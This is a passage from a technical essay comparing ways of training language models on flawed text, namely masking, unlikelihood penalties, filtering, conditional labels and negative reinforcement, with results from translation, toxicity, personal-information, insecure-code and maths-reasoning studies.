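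The order of the steps may matter, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test a version that drops the later text without penalising the errors. Once that text is gone, the penalty might add more or less than 0.163 points. Dropping the text also leaves fewer correct words to balance the penalty, so the penalty becomes a larger part of the total loss, and some of the 61% could come from that. The untested version is SFT on each translation up to its first error, which would be an easy baseline for anyone with similar data.

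It isn't clear why dropping the later text helped so much in only one language pair. The English–German test consisted of whole paragraphs, and one guess is that a model which has learned to continue from its mistakes can do more damage in a longer text.

The choice of penalty matters more than whether to use one. When Zhang and colleagues replaced unlikelihood with negative likelihood in full TWA, the English–German score was 3.477, about the same as with masking. The Chinese–English score was 4.730, much worse than with SFT on all the text, including the errors.

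They also compared TWA with filtering. For this test, they added a human reference translation of each source text. The model trained with filtering used only these references and the translations with no marked errors.

| Training, with references | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 4.203 | 4.938 |
| SFT on everything | 3.159 | 4.094 |
| Filtering, then SFT | 2.950 | 4.004 |
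| Unlikelihood on every translation with an error | 3.158 | 3.993 |
| TWA | 2.882 | 3.965 |

Filtering achieved about 95% of TWA's improvement over the starting model in both language pairs, and it requires only a yes-or-no judgement of each translation. TWA's lead was significant in English–German. In Chinese–English, TWA scored 0.290 on COMET and filtering scored 0.289, and Zhang and colleagues don't describe that lead as significant.

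The model in the fourth row is trained on the same clean translations as in filtering, but it is also penalised for every other translation as a whole, including the correct words. This scored 0.21 points worse than filtering in English–German and made almost no difference in Chinese–English. The penalty therefore clearly helped only when the error marks kept it from applying to correct words.

Filtering depends on a supply of clean text, which here came from the references. Zhang and colleagues note that many systems in the 2024 contest produced better translations than the human references, so good examples to imitate are becoming harder to find. But better systems also make fewer errors, so more of their translations would pass a filter.

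### Good text that filtering throws away

The usual objection to filtering is that good and bad text often occur together. A document containing one insult may be otherwise informative, and a model that has never read an insult may be poor at recognising one. Korbak, Shi and colleagues argue in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) that filtering out all undesirable text severely limits a model's abilities, and that less varied training data can make the model less robust and more biased.

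"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" tested several ways of handling bad text by training models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. Automatic tools scored the text for toxic language, personal information or violations of Python's style guide. Filtering removed the worst documents and repeated the rest to keep the number of training tokens the same. Unlikelihood training penalised every token in a bad sentence or line of code. *Conditional training* put a "good" or "bad" label before each sentence or line, trained on everything, and then prompted the model with the "good" label to generate text.

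Conditional training offered the best overall trade-off. It cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and mostly preserved the model's abilities. Filtering was the best or second-best method at reducing bad text in all three tasks. But in two of them, personal information and code, it moved the model's predictions further from those of a much stronger model than any other method did. Unlikelihood's results varied widely.

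| Task | Reduction in bad text | Resistance to prompts designed to provoke it | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic language | Large | The best of all methods, by a wide margin | Very poor at predicting the last word of a passage |
| Personal information | Slight | The worst of all methods | As good as ordinary training |
| Python style | Slight | Better than ordinary training | The lowest scores on programming problems |

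The result on personal information was probably poor because penalising one piece of it makes others more likely. The detector counted names, addresses and phone numbers. If training makes "Smith" less likely after "Dear Mr", much of the freed probability goes to "Jones", which is also a name. A label for the whole category doesn't have this problem.

These experiments don't fairly compare penalising bad text with leaving it out, because filtering removed whole documents based on their average score, while the penalty applied to single sentences or lines. Filtering therefore discarded good sentences in bad documents and kept bad sentences in good ones. Masking the bad sentences would have been the natural counterpart to the penalty, but Korbak and colleagues didn't include it. The models are also tiny by current standards.

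More recent work suggests that precision matters a great deal even when the aim is only to leave text out. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tries to keep medical knowledge out of a model while preserving everything else. For the largest models tested, removing individual tokens reduced medical ability as much as cutting training computation more than 7,000-fold, while removing whole documents was equivalent to a cut of about 30-fold. The advantage of token filtering grew with larger training runs. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) applies a similar approach to fine-tuning. It ranks all the tokens in a dataset by how much they threaten the model's safety and masks the top share, so it can mask many tokens in a risky example and none in a harmless one.

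### Masking against a penalty on the same text

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues' *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) provides the most direct comparison of masking and unlikelihood outside translation. They continued pretraining OLMo 1B, an open one-billion-parameter model, on about 4 billion tokens, roughly 5% of them from Reddit documents that a toxicity filter had rejected. A classifier scored each sentence, and training either masked the toxic ones or penalised them. Both methods kept these sentences in the model's context for the text that followed.

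Compared with ordinary training on the same documents, both methods made the model better at recognising toxic comments and kept its own writing much less toxic. Training on only the harmless Reddit sentences didn't improve recognition, which supports the argument against filtering.

But penalising sentences required more certain labels than masking them. Wang and colleagues could mask every sentence that the classifier flagged as possibly toxic. Penalising all of those sentences made the model slightly worse, so they penalised only the ones rated almost certainly toxic. Even then, the model predicted harmless text from the same source less well than it did with masking. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 17.91 on new non-toxic Reddit comments with the penalty and 17.14 with masking. On general text, perplexity was the same with both methods.

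In a second experiment, they fine-tuned the model on facts about invented authors and tried to stop it from writing the authors' names. The test questions contained the names, so the original model often copied them.

| Training | Answers containing a name (%) | Fully correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 57.5 | 3.5 |
| SFT on everything | 34.3 | 28.2 |
| Names masked | 4.1 | 20.8 |
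| Names penalised | 1.5 | 22.3 |

Masking alone, without a penalty, removed most of the names. This is probably because the training text also refers to the authors as "he" or "she", so SFT made those pronouns more likely and names less likely. A penalty adds little when the rest of the training already teaches the model a good alternative.

### Labels and warnings

Labelling makes the fullest use of bad text, since the model trains on all of it, but the model may learn the bad text and ignore the label. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, tested this by fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on insecure code, with or without warnings such as "DO NOT USE", and then giving it ordinary programming requests.

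| Training data added | Outputs with insecure code (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 16.7 |
| Insecure code without warnings | 83.3 |
| Insecure code with warnings | 76.7 |
| Descriptions of the weaknesses, without code | 33.3 |
| Secure code only | 10.0 |

The warnings made no statistically significant difference. However, every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/30, which suggests that each condition may have had only about 30 outputs, too few to detect a moderate benefit.

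Enkhbayar concludes that models learn what tends to follow a context and not why it is there. That seems right, but labels can still work. Every output from the model trained on warnings also contained the warning, so the model had learned the connection between the warning and the insecure code very well, but it hadn't learned to avoid writing the warning. Conditional training addresses this by also labelling good text and explicitly asking for it.

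*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) instead labels unsafe text with a new token and leaves that token out of the loss, so the model learns what follows the label without learning to write the label. In a 120-billion-parameter model later fine-tuned on risky advice, masking the label made the model markedly safer than training on the label did. The paper describes the mechanism as poorly understood, but Enkhbayar's result suggests one explanation, which is that a model that never writes the label is less likely to write what follows it.

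### What models learn from wrong answers

So far, penalising bad text has improved results only a little over carefully leaving it out. The strongest evidence for using bad text comes from questions with right and wrong answers. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained two copies of Mistral 7B on school science questions, one on correct answers and the other on wrong ones. They then chose the answer whose log-probability under the first copy most exceeded its log-probability under the second.

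The original model got 60% of the test questions right, and SFT on 6,615 correct answers raised this to 66%. Using the second copy as well raised it to 81%. Most of that improvement came as the number of wrong answers rose from 64 to 256. Going from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points, whereas doubling the number of correct answers added less than 1. A model can't learn much science from a few dozen wrong answers, so Hamdan and Yuret infer that it already had the knowledge and learned to separate true answers from plausible but false ones.

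Near-misses worked best as wrong answers. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", "salt water" was more useful than an irrelevant phrase from another science question. But even unrelated text, such as "is playing the piano", raised accuracy to about 70%. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the subtraction itself, which cancels the model's general preference for certain wordings.

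The method is also seriously limited because it scores answers that someone else has written, and the two copies can't easily generate text together. The second copy is also trained to imitate wrong answers, so the method doesn't penalise them as the unlikelihood loss does. SFT on correct answers barely lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones, and this is the finding that carries over most safely. It is the opposite of what happened with the authors' names, and it leaves more probability for a penalty to remove.

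Di, Han and colleagues (2026) applied the idea of near-misses to DPO in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to write convincing solutions to maths problems that end in a wrong answer, then used these as the rejected responses. The models they trained with DPO had already been through ordinary reinforcement learning. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks. These differ from the published averages because the paper divides the sum of the seven scores by eight.

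| Training after reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| DPO with ordinary wrong solutions | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| DPO with plausible wrong solutions | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |
| SFT on wrong solutions | 43.3 | 36.4 | 26.8 |

Plausible errors improved all three models by less than a point, while ordinary wrong solutions made them worse. In an automated check, the ordinary solutions mostly contained obvious flaws in logic, and the plausible ones mostly relied on a false fact or theorem within a coherent argument.

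In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained one version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by only reinforcing its correct attempts at maths problems and another by only penalising its wrong ones. During training, the model attempted each problem eight times, and a program checked the final answers. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and the percentage solved at least once in 256 attempts.

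| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Only reinforcing correct attempts | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Only penalising wrong attempts | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO, which does both | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |

Penalties alone produced nearly all of the improvement in first attempts on MATH. They also preserved the variety of the model's solutions, whereas reinforcing correct attempts reduced it. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the lead of 53.3% over 46.7% is a difference of two problems, but the pattern is the same on MATH, a much larger test.

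This success is surprising, because penalising whole responses did nothing useful in translation. One likely reason is how the penalty varies with a token's probability. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, the loss on a token in a wrong attempt is its probability p, so the push on its logit is p(1 − p). This is the product of the pushes from unlikelihood and negative likelihood, and it approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The penalty therefore hardly changes grammar and routine steps that the model is sure of, unlike plain unlikelihood.

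The other likely reason is that the model wrote the wrong attempts itself, moments before training on them, so the penalty falls on mistakes it actually makes and stops once it no longer makes them. The penalty also rarely falls on very unlikely tokens, where squeezing is worst. In these experiments, reinforcing correct attempts was what reduced variety, although Huo and colleagues blamed squeezing for the lack of variety after reinforcement learning.

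Zhu and colleagues conclude that a penalty refines what the model already knows. They recommend strong penalties mainly for models with good prior knowledge, such as the Qwen family. Their best overall method kept the full penalty and reinforced correct attempts at a tenth of the strength.

### Imitating wrong reasoning

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning from Mistakes* that imitating wrong solutions can help a model, although it should do harm if those solutions are worth penalising. They had Qwen3-8B solve maths problems, sorted its solutions by whether the final answer matched the reference, and used each set separately for ordinary SFT. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.5 on maths benchmarks after training on either set. On general reasoning benchmarks, it averaged 51.4 after training on the correct solutions and 66.2 after training on the wrong ones. Across five models, general reasoning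 scores were 12 points higher after training on the wrong solutions.

Tian and colleagues point out that a solution with a wrong final answer often contains many valid steps. They also argue that the variety of mistakes keeps the model from learning shortcuts that work only in maths.

Their own analysis suggests a simpler reason for caution, which is that many of the "wrong" maths solutions may have been right. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the errors, and it put 2,599 of the 3,660 solutions, or 71%, in a category called "evaluation system". Di and colleagues, who use the same classification, define this category as an incorrect reference answer or a failure to read the model's answer properly. The benefit was smaller in a second dataset, of exam questions in many subjects, where more of the errors were real. Only 23% of them were in this category, and the wrong solutions' lead on benchmarks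 outside the training subject shrank to 2 points in maths and 1.4 on other reasoning tasks.

SFT on wrong solutions also lowered the average scores of all three models Di and colleagues tested. Those models had already been trained with reinforcement learning, which may leave less to gain. Neither result justifies training on errors in general. But Tian and colleagues' experiments are a strong argument against discarding a whole solution because a program rejected its final answer, and an even stronger one against penalising every word of it.

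### When a penalty should add something

A rough calculation helps to explain why penalties succeed in some of these experiments and not in others. Suppose the model gives a marked word a probability of p. Let a be the chance that the mark is right, and v the chance that whatever the model would write instead is right. If the mark is right, removing the word turns p × v of the probability from wrong to right. If the mark is wrong, it turns p × (1 − v) from right to wrong. The average gain is

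p × [a × v − (1 − a) × (1 − v)] = p × (a + v − 1)

Masking doesn't change the word's probability, so its gain at that position is zero. A penalty therefore does better than masking when a + v is greater than 1. If the model gives "disguise" a probability of 0.4, the mark is 90% reliable (a = 0.9) and the alternatives are right half the time (v = 0.5), the penalty makes a correct word 16 percentage points more likely. If the mark is only 20% reliable and the other values stay the same, the penalty makes a correct word 12 points less likely.

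The calculation treats all errors as equally bad and ignores effects on other positions, so it can indicate the direction of the effect but not its size. It still explains an odd result: Welleck and colleagues reduced repetition by penalising a random tenth of the tokens. About 43% of the phrases in their text were repeats, so a random mark was right about that often, and almost any alternative is better than another repeat.

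For p to be large, the model has to make the error itself. Zhu and colleagues' method guarantees this by penalising the model's own attempts. The translation experiments used other systems' errors, which could be one reason the penalty added so little, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how likely their model was to make those errors. p also has to remain large after training on good text. OLMo initially wrote names in more than half its answers, but after masking there were almost none left for the penalty to remove. None of these experiments sorted marked words by probability to see where the penalty helped, although a developer could do so with a single run of the model over the data.

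Plausible errors are more useful partly because they tend to have a higher p, since SFT doesn't remove them. They may also teach a distinction that applies elsewhere. To reject "salt water" as a compound, a model has to represent the difference between a compound and a mixture, whereas it can reject "is playing the piano" without knowing any chemistry. Results from Hamdan and Yuret and from Di and colleagues support this, though the gains Di and colleagues found were small.

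The evidence is clearest on the accuracy of the marks. Di and colleagues dropped the requirement that rejected solutions be wrong, so some could be correct. When they trained Qwen2.5 7B directly on these pairs, without reinforcement learning first, its average on the maths benchmarks fell from 33.3 to 27.0. With the requirement in place, it rose to 34.5. Mislabelled examples therefore lowered the average about five times as much as accurate ones raised it. Wang and colleagues' trouble with possibly toxic sentences is a milder case of the same problem. Doubtful marks are still useful for masking, where a false mark only means losing a training example.

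The quality of the alternatives is harder to check, because most experiments don't report what the model would have written instead. Korbak and colleagues' result on personal information fits the idea that a penalty fails when the model's next choice is just as bad. Zhang and colleagues' weaker result in Chinese–English fits too, since the starting model scored much lower there than in English–German and its second choices were probably worse. Zhu and colleagues' success with strong Qwen models is also consistent with this idea, but they didn't repeat the experiment on a weak model. When the model has no good alternative, a correction or a preference pair will help more than a stronger penalty because it supplies one.
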